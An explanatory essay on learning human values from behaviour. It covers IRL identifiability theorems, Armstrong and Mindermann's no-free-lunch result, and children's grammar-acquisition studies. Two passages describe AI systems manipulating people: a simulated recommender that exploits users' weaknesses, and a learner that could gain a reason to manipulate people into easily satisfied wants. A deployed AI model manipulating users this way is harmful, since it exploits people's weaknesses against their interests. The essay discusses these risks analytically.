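The guarantee fails if the transition dynamics change by any amount, even for one action in one state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. After such a change, for any behaviour the learner could have seen in the old environment, there are two reward functions that both fit it perfectly but have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions never affect what happens next.

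A tiny change in the odds can produce a large disagreement between reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Suppose a person can bet on a fair coin. Adding 1,000 to the reward for winning and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for losing leaves the average reward unchanged, so the person behaves as before. But if the coin comes up in the person's favour 51% of the time, this adjustment makes the bet 20 points more attractive. Subtracting 1,000 from winning and adding it to losing would instead make the bet 20 points less attractive. Both versions fit the old behaviour equally well, and we can make their disagreement as large as we want by replacing 1,000 with a larger number.

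The same thing happens with discounting in the two-room example. Suppose B is worth d more than A. Every reward function of this kind makes Maya equally likely to move or stay when γ is 0.5. With any other discount factor, the log odds that she moves out of A are (γ − 0.5) × d. If γ rises to 0.51, she will almost certainly move if d is 1,000 and almost certainly stay if d is −1,000.

These worst cases, however, rely on extreme reward functions that few people would take seriously. Suppose the learner knew that no two of Maya's rewards differ by more than 3. Then d must lie between −2 and 2, and at γ = 0.51 her chance of moving out of A must lie between 49.5% and 50.5%. Even this crude limit on the differences between rewards is enough to make a small change in patience harmless here. It helps much less with a large change, such as jamming the door, after which Maya might stay put anywhere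 from 27% to 73% of the time.

Skalse and Abate discuss such restrictions in an appendix. For instance, if the learner considers only reward functions that reward a single transition, potential shaping is impossible and their result about discounting no longer applies. If the true reward function is probably simple or zero almost everywhere, a learner that looks for such functions may get close to it with high probability. The assumption has to be true, though. In the two rooms, a learner that prefers simple explanations will choose the flat reward, which is a mistake if Maya's real reward is lopsided.

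This is a clear case of a poverty of the stimulus argument that succeeds in its weak form. Even unlimited data from one environment do not determine the reward function, so the machine needs something else to narrow it down if it is to cope with a new environment. But the theorems give no reason to think that what it needs must be specific to human values. Limits on the size of rewards, a preference for simplicity and a preference for rewards that are mostly zero are very general assumptions. Data of a different kind might also help.

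### Adding a second environment

The jammed door helps an observer who can watch what Maya does, although it was a problem for the observer who had to predict it. Since both actions now leave her in A, her choices there reveal only the difference in immediate reward. If she stays put 73% of the time, moving must be worth 1 less than staying. Given her even split when the door worked, B must then be worth 2 more than A. This determines every reward, up to a constant that makes no difference.

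Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If a learner observes behavior under the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, or with two discount factors in an environment with enough variety, it can recover the reward function up to a constant. Because it knows λ, it does not have to estimate the scale separately. In the two rooms, a change in patience distinguishes the two rewards just as a jammed door does. If γ rises to 0.9, Maya should move out of A 69% of the time under the lopsided reward, but still 50% of the time under the flat reward.

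In practice, the two environments must differ enough for the rewards to predict detectably different behaviour. If γ rises only to 0.51, the lopsided reward predicts 50.5%. Mathematically, this is enough to distinguish it from the flat reward, but the observer would need about 40,000 choices for a gap of half a percentage point to equal two standard errors. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

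Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough for a learner to recover the reward function. With n states and two environments, the learner has 2n unknown values, n for each environment. Every action in every state gives an equation that links them, because both environments must yield the same reward for it. One unknown always remains, since adding a constant to all rewards does not change behaviour. The learner can therefore recover the reward function, up to that constant, if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The number of independent equations is the rank of a matrix built from the transition dynamics and discount factors. For Maya with the door working and then jammed, the matrix has rank 3, which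 equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the learner can recover her reward function. The test extends to any number of environments. The rank can change when the estimates of the transition dynamics are slightly off, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case.

They also found that no number of environments is enough in one common situation, where part of the reward depends only on an exogenous variable. A variable such as the weather is exogenous if its changes over time depend only on its own past, so that nothing the person does affects it. Suppose a man's reward goes up by 5 whenever the sun shines. Because he cannot make it shine, the extra 5 favours no action over any other, and he behaves just as he would without it. This holds in every environment where the weather is exogenous, so watching him in a hundred of them would not reveal how much he likes sunshine.

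It would be different if he could move to Spain, because his actions would then affect how much sun he gets. For the same reason, the missing information does not matter as long as nobody can control the weather, but it would matter if a machine could change the weather and had to predict whether people would like the result. Behaviour does not reveal how people value things they cannot influence, which corresponds exactly to De Font-Reaulx's point that people never get to act on most of what they care about. New technology may bring some of the things they cannot influence under control.

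### Assuming more about the reward

Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can also be enough if the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, and the states are linked in the right way. The state-only assumption rules out the lopsided reward, which treats staying in A and moving out of A differently. But people often care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up, so a learner that makes this assumption will misread Maya if she hates opening doors.

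Designers can also decide in advance which features of a situation matter, and let the learner find only their weights. Rolland and colleagues show that this makes identification easier, and that fewer features make it easier still. For a driver, the features might be travel time, distance and hills. Such a list is a built-in domain-specific prior, and it may omit something that matters. If the driver chooses a road because it passes her mother's house, and that isn't on the list, the learner will attribute her choice to something else.

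A learner that only needs to act well in one particular new environment may not need to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits the observed environments will also lead to an optimal policy in the new one. The reward function is still ambiguous, but the remaining differences do not prevent the learner from acting optimally in that environment.

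### How much data it takes

So far the learner has had unlimited data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many observations a learner needs when it must estimate both the transition dynamics and an expert's policy from samples. The expert chooses optimally, and the learner tries to find the feasible set, which contains all the reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal. The learner can place the expert in any state and see what the expert does.

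In the worst case, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

(H³ S A / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task, ε the error the learner will accept, and δ the chance of failure it will accept. Sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this, so no cleverer strategy can do much better in the worst case.

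Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of samples required by eight, and halving the error multiplies it by four. For a small world with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10 billion samples, times an unspecified constant. The constant could lower this considerably, and real environments usually have structure that a learner can exploit. Still, with requirements of this size, a learner can have too little data even where identifiability is not the obstacle. More samples also only help the learner estimate the feasible set more accurately. They don't shrink the set, so the learner still can't tell from them which reward function in it is the right one.

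Metelli and colleagues also found that assuming reward depends only on the state, which seems sensible and helps with identifiability, can make the estimate less stable. If the only restriction is that rewards lie between −1 and 1, a small error in the transition dynamics causes only a small error in the feasible set. The limit on Maya's rewards had the same effect. With the added assumption, a small error can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose an expert turns down a gamble with exactly even odds of outcomes X and Y, and chooses one that leads to X 50.1% of the time and to Y otherwise. Under the assumption, X must be at least as good as Y. But if the learner estimates the 50.1% as 49.9%, a difference too small to measure reliably, it will conclude that Y is at least as good as X. Without the assumption, the learner could have attributed the choice to a liking for the action itself.

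Most records of human behaviour are fixed, so the learner cannot ask what the person would have done in some other state. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) finds that in this case the feasible set, as originally defined, is no longer a useful target. It proposes two other targets, a set inside the feasible set and a set that contains it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest such sets that a learner can find from fixed records.

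### Which conditions human data could meet

Roads close, prices rise and families move to other cities, and each change lets researchers observe the same person choosing under new conditions. Route choice is probably the most favourable case for learning preferences, because people choose routes often, face many different road layouts, and make choices whose consequences are easy to measure. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning, describe a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

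Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and Rawat and Rust report that the tax has changed too little for economists to learn from past changes what a lower one would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the owners would do under other taxes. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that such predictions must rely on assumptions about preferences as well as on the observed behaviour.

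The reward function must also stay the same when the environment changes. This assumption is reasonable for a commuter whose usual bridge has closed, but less so for someone who emigrates and comes to like different things. A learner could instead compare different people, such as drivers in two cities, but then it has to assume that they want the same things. The data can sometimes show that such an assumption is false. Two environments often provide more equations than unknowns, and if the reward changed between them, there may be no single reward function that satisfies them all.

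Varying the discount factor is harder, because people can't become more patient on request, and comparing patient people with impatient ones is unreliable because they may differ in other ways. In a laboratory, an experimenter can get a similar effect by changing the probability that a task continues after each round, since people give less weight to a reward that may never arrive.

A known deadline can help too. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can often identify an unchanging reward function from how behaviour shifts as the deadline approaches, if it knows what the final state is worth to the person. Suppose Maya has to leave the building after one more hour and doesn't care which room she leaves from. She has no reason to plan ahead, so under the lopsided reward she stays in A 73% of the time, just as she did with the door jammed. People face deadlines like this at the end of a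 lease or on the last day of a holiday, but an observer would need to see many of them.

The hardest condition to meet is that the learner must know the probability of every action in every state. This is realistic for lunch orders and routes to work. But a person decides whether to marry, emigrate or refuse medical treatment only a few times, if ever, and these are the choices where a mistake about someone's values would matter most. An experimenter cannot stage them repeatedly to see how the person's choices vary. Even with good enough data, all these results assume that the learner knows how a person's values lead to choices, and the learner does not know this for real people.

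## Theorems about reward functions when the decision model is unknown or wrong

Nora says she is on a diet. She buys salad at the supermarket, but whenever a colleague brings cake to the office, she eats a slice. Most people would conclude that Nora wants to lose weight and has trouble resisting cake. This explanation combines a reward function (she wants to be thinner) with a decision model (she gives in when cake is in front of her), and an observer sees only the behavior they produce together. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano says the difficulty is separating the good part of human decisions from the bad part.

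Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could infer about a person's reward function without assuming anything about the decision model. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the decision model and R is the reward function. A pair fits the person if p(R), the policy that p produces from R, equals the person's actual policy, π.

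They also give the observer all possible behavioural data, because it knows π completely and therefore what Nora would do in every situation, including those she will never be in. Seeing a second environment allowed an observer to work out Maya's rewards, but it adds nothing here because π already covers every environment.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a decision model p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the model that returns π for every reward function. According to this model, Nora would eat the same slice of cake whether she wanted to lose weight, gain weight or collect stamps. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

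The theorem has a simple Bayesian version. To judge how well a reward function explains Nora's behaviour, a learner has to average over decision models:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

Without P(p), the prior over decision models, this sum has no value, so the learner cannot even begin to compare reward functions.

There is a limit to how well a cautious machine can do by looking for a plan that works reasonably well whatever Nora wants. A plan's regret is the value it loses compared with the best possible plan, measured by the true reward function. For every plan, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

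To see why, take any reward function R and its negative, −R. The plan's regret under R is the gap between the best achievable value and the plan's value. Its regret under −R is the gap between the plan's value and the worst achievable value. These two gaps add up to the distance from best to worst, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. For example, suppose the machine must choose between two options, one worth 1 to Nora and the other −1, and it doesn't know which is which. The worst possible regret is 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

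Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted reward signals. NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, put the reviewers' reports online. One reviewer thought that applying the bound to human preferences took little extra work, and that the paper's real contribution was its treatment of simplicity. A preference for simple hypotheses gets around other no-free-lunch theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not get around theirs.

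### Other explanations for a slice of cake

They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants. Two of them use a made-up reward function, R_π, which gives Nora 1 point for doing what she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The table compares all three pairs with the sensible explanation and its mirror image.

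| Explanation | What Nora wants | How she chooses | What a machine acting on it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To lose weight | Fairly well, but gives in to cake | Keep cake out of sight |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same things whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does (R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Help her carry on as before |
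| Perfectly anti-rational | To do anything except what she does (−R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |
| Sensible, negated | To gain weight | Fairly badly, but succeeds when there is cake | Bring more cake |

The method in the last row works on any pair of a decision model and a reward function. The negative of a decision model p, written −p, is the model that treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If you negate both the decision model and the reward function, the minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). The new pair gives Nora exactly the same behavior but the opposite reward function.

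The perfectly rational explanation is close to a standard method in economics. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed, economists infer what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a good approximation in many cases, but point out that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

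Companies make a similar assumption when they treat clicks or viewing time as a measure of what users want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender with 150 users. Whether a user finished a video depended equally on how well it suited their preferences and how well it exploited their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When a recommender had full information about the users and chose the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it about 77% of the time but were left worse off than if they had done something else (an average score of −2.4, where 0 means no gain or loss). When it instead chose the video they would most enjoy, they finished only 46% of the time, but the average score was about +3. These scores depend on payoffs that the researchers chose. Still, the first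 recommender's predictions were accurate, and the harm came entirely from treating users' weaknesses as preferences.

### Why simplicity is not enough

The obvious response is that the degenerate explanations are contrived, so a learner with a preference for simplicity should reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner does, by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. It turns out that the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure:

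1. Any pair that fits Nora can be turned into her policy by applying p to R, which takes a few extra instructions. So the shortest program for her policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.
2. A program for her policy can be turned into any of the three degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. For example, to compute R_π, check whether an action is the one that the policy would choose, and return 1 or 0.
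3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and these conversions cost 50 bits in total, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050.

A difference of 50 bits is small relative to the length of the programs, but an ideal learner halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so it would favour a pair that is 50 bits shorter by about a quadrillion to one. If the sensible pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity could still pick it out from the three degenerate pairs. One of the NIPS reviewers made a related complaint about the draft, that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so being "among the simplest" might not mean much.

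Negation is harder to deal with. The negated version of the sensible pair needs only two extra minus signs, and perhaps none, because "maximise" and "minimise" are equally short instructions, as are "pounds lost" and "pounds gained". A learner that used program length to decide whether Nora wants to lose weight or gain it would be relying on an accident of the programming language.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

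The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the conversions above, such as applying a decision model to a reward function or negating both, need only short programs. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify. But someone could design a language in which a single 0 stands for the sensible explanation of Nora and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. A preference for simplicity would give the right answer in that language, but only because its designer had built the answer in. No definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted.

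Given such a language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that negating a pair hardly changes its length. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they support this with three informal arguments.

A sensible account of people has to contain a great deal of detail about their mistakes. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. Such an account has to specify how much of each price was due to anchoring, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

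Another is that judgments about rationality depend on who is making them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, is rational. Some participants changed their minds about it after hearing an argument. So a sensible account of Nora would also contain information about the culture and history of the person giving it, which isn't in her policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

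These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the simplest alternative. In physics, for example, someone could replace Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions with a "law" that lists every position the planets will ever occupy and needs no starting positions. This is also a degenerate pair, and it is only slightly more complicated than the simplest way of generating the list. Simplicity is still useful in astronomy because the laws and starting positions together are presumably that simplest way. Similarly, Nora's wants and weaknesses could be very complicated and still be the shortest explanation of what she does.

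But that seems unlikely. The shortest recipe for Nora's behaviour probably describes her brain and what has happened to it, and there's no reason to expect it to have a separate part for her wants. A learner could predict everything she does without deciding which of her choices were mistakes, so it would need extra information to identify them. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but it is a guess about how human minds are built, and it has not been proved or disproved mathematically.

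The argument from negation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Physics has an equivalent here too. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" for every electric charge, all their predictions would stay the same, so the ambiguity is harmless. But a machine meant to help Nora has to know whether she wants to lose weight or gain it.

### Other ways of measuring simplicity

A learner could also prefer explanations that are quick to compute. This would not penalise the indifferent explanation, which runs as fast as the policy. The perfectly rational explanation seems slower, because with ten possible actions it has to run the policy ten times to find out which one earns the point. Armstrong and Mindermann get around this by allowing the decision model to read the program that computes the reward function, detect that it rewards whichever action the policy chooses, and run the policy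 once.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the decision model doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would allow a patchwork in which, say, Nora is indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends. None of these proposals rules out the negated pair, which is about as long and as fast as the original and divides the complexity in the same way.

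Machine learning engineers rarely use Kolmogorov complexity. They instead use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Introducing a blog post in which Armstrong presented an early version of the argument, Rohin Shah noted that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, but he thought it suggested that regularisation would fail too.

### Looking inside the brain

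Scientists can observe more about people than their behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside a person would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can win only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money, and think from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he is ahead.

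If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. One version of the program calculates the probability of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that probability from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the code this way relies on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest. A brain has no named variables, so a scientist would have to decide which pattern of activity is an estimate of the chance of winning and which is a desire.

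An example in Armstrong's post shows that an observer can know an agent's full algorithm and still not know what the agent wants. The agent's whole algorithm is to press one button until somebody presses a switch, then press a different button. The agent may have always wanted to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may have always wanted to press the second, in which case the switch freed it from a constraint. Or the switch may have changed what it wants.

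A commenter on the post proposed using evolutionary fitness to decide. If the switch reduces the agent's fitness, it has damaged the agent, and the original preference was the real one. This assumes that the agent wants whatever serves its fitness, which would imply that people who use contraception are malfunctioning. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar proposal, to treat biases as behaviour that was rational in ancestral environments, partly because people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

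Manipulative advertising is one real counterpart of the switch. When someone sees a manipulative advertisement and then buys the product, one explanation that fits their policy is that they rationally wanted the product once the advertisement appeared. A machine that gives this explanation even a small probability could have a reason to manipulate people, if manipulation would leave them with wants that are very easy to satisfy.

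### Asking people about their mistakes

When Nora finishes her cake, she says, "I shouldn't have eaten that." Her remark is also behaviour, and her policy already includes everything she would say in reply to any question. If we assume she is perfectly rational, we can explain the remark by saying that she wanted to make it, whether or not she meant it. To treat it as a true report about her values, and so as evidence that eating the cake was a mistake, a machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Neither assumption follows from her behaviour.

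But the assumption is mild, and a few like it might be enough. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong 2020) presents this as the optimistic scenario. In it, people give the machine a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias", and from these it learns roughly what preferences, beliefs and biases are. It can then make sense of psychology papers, novels and other writing about human motives, and learn far more from them than it did from the labels. Evidence on language models is needed to judge how well text can play this role.

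In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for a machine to separate them from a few examples. Anchoring, for instance, looks much like a taste. Someone who pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number has a bias, and someone who pays more for a nicer flavour has a preference, but in both cases a change in circumstances changes the price the person will pay. A machine that had learned the wrong boundary between biases and tastes would also misread the psychology papers, so reading more of them might not correct it. Armstrong doesn't say which scenario is more likely, and the theorems don't show which is.

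In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Nora eats the cake, but she might say no if a machine proposed ordering her one. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from a bias. Martin expects that this comparison would reduce the number of labels needed but not eliminate them. The machine would still have to decide which response is less biased, since Nora might turn down the cake only because she thinks she ought to.

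### Assuming some rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions "normative" and do not consider the problem hopeless. Many possible assumptions lie between perfect rationality, which is too strong, and simplicity, which is too weak. One approach is to assume at first that people are approximately rational, then let the machine adjust the decision model to fit their behaviour. In Filan (2020), Shah discusses an attempt to learn people's goals and their characteristic errors together in this way. Its results are discussed with the other experiments.

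Commenters on Armstrong's post argued at length about how much a machine would have to assume. One critic described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich, when stabbing oneself was also an option, and argued that this one observation is enough to rule out the anti-rational explanation. But that explanation fits the observation too, because it implies that the critic wanted the stabbing and failed to get it, as they fail to get everything they want. The observation counts against it only if we assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Hardly anyone would deny that assumption, and it immediately rules out the negated explanations, so this part of the mathematical argument is the easiest to escape in practice, even though it is the most secure.

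Suppose that in 100 choices about food, Nora eats healthily 85 times and has cake 15 times. If we assume she gets what she wants at least 80% of the time, we can rule out that she wants to gain weight, since she would be succeeding only 15% of the time. But the assumption doesn't settle the harder question of whether she wants to diet and slipped 15 times, or wants a healthy diet with an occasional treat and already has it. Whether a machine should hide the next cake depends on which is true.

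Armstrong replied to the critic that any particular bad explanation is easy to rule out, but so many remain that adding enough assumptions to rule them all out would amount to writing out the right answer by hand. The critic thought a machine could generalise from a reasonably large set of examples. Gorman and Armstrong later argued that the task needs at least semi-supervised learning, with normative assumptions as the labelled examples. Their assumptions include "someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry" and "moral values matter more than tastes". They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so it matters how well a machine could generalise from a partial one. Neither side in the comments had evidence about this.

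### When the assumed model is wrong

Any assumptions simple enough to program will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the decision model a learner can tolerate. They call an assumed model robust to a real one if a learner that interprets real behaviour through the assumed model always ends up with a reward function equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they agree on which policies are best. Assuming that the learner knows the environment and the discount factor, the results are as follows:

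| Assumed decision model | Errors tolerated if the full ranking must be right | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong noise level | Any error, provided every action has some probability and the best actions are always the most probable |
| Entropy-maximising | Wrong weight on entropy | Some others, with no simple description |

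An error in the assumed noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Ben takes anchovies over tuna 73% of the time. If β is 1, he values them by 1 point more. A learner that assumes β is 5 concludes that the difference is only 0.2 points, but it still ranks anchovies first. The optimality model, by contrast, assumes that Ben never makes mistakes, so if he takes the tuna just once in a hundred visits, the learner must conclude that tuna is as good as anchovies.

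The Boltzmann model does better when only the best policies matter. Suppose a man likes apples most, then nuts, then crisps, but advertising makes him choose crisps more often than nuts. As long as he chooses apples most often, the learner will correctly conclude that apples are best, although it will rank crisps above nuts. So a learner using this model can still identify the best option when mistakes are less common than the right choice. But Nora usually eats cake when there is some in the office, so if declining is best for her, a learner that assumes random noise will mistake her habit for a preference.

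The learner must also be right about how much the person values the future and what the person's actions lead to. Suppose a woman takes £100 now over £110 next year. If her discount factor is 0.8, next year's money is worth £88 to her and her choice makes sense. A learner that assumes 0.95 values it at £104.50, so it has to find another reason for her choice. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard decision models is robust to even the smallest error in the discount factor or the transition dynamics. The one exception is that the discount factor doesn't matter where actions never affect what happens next. Any constant discount factor is almost bound to be wrong for real people, because psychologists find that people don't discount at a constant rate.

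Like the theorems about new environments, these describe worst cases, and a small error doesn't have to do great damage. Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous decision model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour, but this too is a worst case. The proof relies on people who hardly care about anything. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a tiny measurement error can reverse the inferred preference, but that person cares very little which drink they get. Skalse and Abate suggest that it would be natural to exclude such reward functions.

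Engineers who train preference models also have to assume a decision model, a rule that connects what people want to which output they pick. Most researchers try to make the rule fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people can be led to express preferences in a way that fits the rule.

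### How people do it

People work out each other's values every day, and they often reach the same conclusions. Nora's colleagues would probably all say that she wants to lose weight and finds cake hard to resist. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, and conclude that people "must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations".

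This is a poverty of the stimulus argument, and its first half is sound. If behaviour and simplicity don't determine the answer and people still agree on one, they must have something else in common. The claim that they didn't learn what they have in common from observations is more doubtful. The theorem is about inferring a person's values from that person's behaviour, but a child also hears thousands of remarks about people, such as "she didn't mean to", "he's just tired" and "you'll regret that". Learning to make the same judgments as adults means learning to predict what they will say. A learner with a general preference for simplicity can do that without first establishing that the adults are right.

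Children also have some access to their own wants. A child who knocks over a jar while reaching for a biscuit knows she only meant to get the biscuit. To apply this to other people, she has to assume that they are like her. This assumption is also a prior, but a much more general one than a list of human values and biases.

People could have learned their shared assumptions from observation, even though observation could not show the assumptions to be correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that Americans and Indians explain behaviour differently suggests that some of these assumptions are learned. The theorem shows that a learner needs normative assumptions, but not that they must be innate or that engineers must write them in by hand. A machine might pick them up from the same kind of remarks that children hear.

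### Discovering values or defining them

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a right answer about what Nora wants. *Learning values, or defining them?* questions this by comparing two uncertain matters. Nobody has checked whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, but either there is one or there isn't. In the 1986 World Cup, Argentina beat England with the help of a handball goal by Diego Maradona that the referee allowed. People can also dispute whether Argentina really won, but more investigation couldn't settle it, because everyone already knows what happened. The answer depends on whether "winning" means the official result or victory within the rules.

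The essay argues that most methods for learning values are proposals about what to count as a person's values, although researchers usually describe them as ways to estimate the person's true reward function. When a method goes wrong, people who believe in a true reward function try to make the method converge on it more reliably. The essay says they should instead ask whether the method is a good definition of human values, even if true values exist, because nobody has defined those values well enough for a method to estimate them.

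Nora's case has some of both. As with the question about the teapot, a machine could in principle find out whether she would pay a colleague to keep cake away from her desk, and whether she would still thank that colleague a year later, since these are facts about her policy. But even if it knew all such facts, it would still have to decide whether to give more weight to the Nora who pays to avoid cake or the Nora who eats it.

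That doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Almost anybody would reject a definition on which Ben wanted anchovies when he had misread the label on the can. But while a child's preference for structured rules helps the child learn a grammar that surrounding speakers already share, an assumption about whether to trust Nora's regrets or her appetite partly determines what the machine is supposed to learn. However well the machine later predicted her behaviour, its success couldn't show that the assumption was right. Gorman and Armstrong suspect that programmers often make such choices without realising it, when they correct an "obvious" error or give an example an "obvious" label.

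## Studies of grammar learning in children and in neural networks

Whether children need an innate grammar depends on what they can do at a given age and on what they have heard by then. Linguists have tried to measure both since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on about as many words as a child hears, to test how much grammar the networks can learn without having one built in.

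### What children say when asked

In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987), Crain and Nakayama tested whether children ever form yes/no questions by moving the first auxiliary to the front. Thirty children, aged from three years and two months to just under six, questioned a Jabba the Hutt doll. One experimenter gave them instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy," and another, working the doll, answered yes or no.

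Simple questions such as "Is the girl tall?" gave the children almost no trouble. The harder ones did. The younger half of the group got 62% of them wrong and the older half 20%. Altogether the children produced 168 of these questions, including 67 ungrammatical ones:

| Error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Extra auxiliary | "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" | 39 |
| Fresh start | "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" | 15 |
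| Other | | 13 |
| First auxiliary moved | "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" | 0 |

Nativists cite the finding that children made this error zero times. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that children never make it. If they made it 1% of the time, an experiment with 168 responses would still have almost a one in five chance of recording no errors.

The extra auxiliaries are also hard to interpret. In "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", the child may have copied the opening "is" from inside the relative clause, which would break the correct rule in a new way. Or the child may have used "is" as a general question marker, like the French "est-ce que", and then repeated the instruction. Five of the six test sentences had "is" in both the relative clause and the main clause, so the opening word usually didn't show where it came from. Crain and Nakayama concluded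 from a second experiment on these errors that children only consider rules based on structure. They attributed at least some of the errors to the difficulty of producing long sentences. The children got 81% right for "The boy who is unhappy is watching Mickey Mouse" but only 42% for "The boy who was holding the plate is crying", although the same rule applies to both.

Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, challenged this conclusion. They heard the supposedly impossible error from a few children, and found that even six- and seven-year-olds got only about 65% of such questions right. They also pointed out that simple neural networks avoid the error by tracking which words tend to go together. "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" contains the pair "who smoking", which English speakers hardly ever say, so a learner could avoid the error without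 knowing anything about phrases. But Yang and colleagues note that early statistical models of this kind failed on other types of sentence.

### How often children hear the decisive questions

Pullum and Scholz searched for the questions that Chomsky said a person might never hear. They included questions that begin with words like "how" and "where", because the two rules can also give different results for these. For example, moving the first auxiliary would produce "How was anyone who awake could not hear that?" instead of "How could anyone who was awake not hear that?"

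They found decisive questions in every collection of text they searched. In a *Wall Street Journal* collection with about 23,000 questions, they had to read only 15 to find one. Toddlers don't read the *Wall Street Journal*, but an adult had also said "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" to a two-year-old called Nina. Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1% of questions are decisive. They then took the children who heard the least speech in a well-known American study, those in families on welfare, and worked out how many decisive questions such a child would hear by the age of three:

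- 10 million words, at about 4 words per utterance, make 2.5 million utterances.
- About 30% of utterances to children are questions, which makes 750,000.
- If 1% of these are decisive, the child hears 7,500.

Even if this estimate is ten times too high, they said, the child still hears 750, and nobody had shown that 750 is too few. They claimed to have shown that nativism's defenders hadn't done the necessary counting, not that nativism was false.

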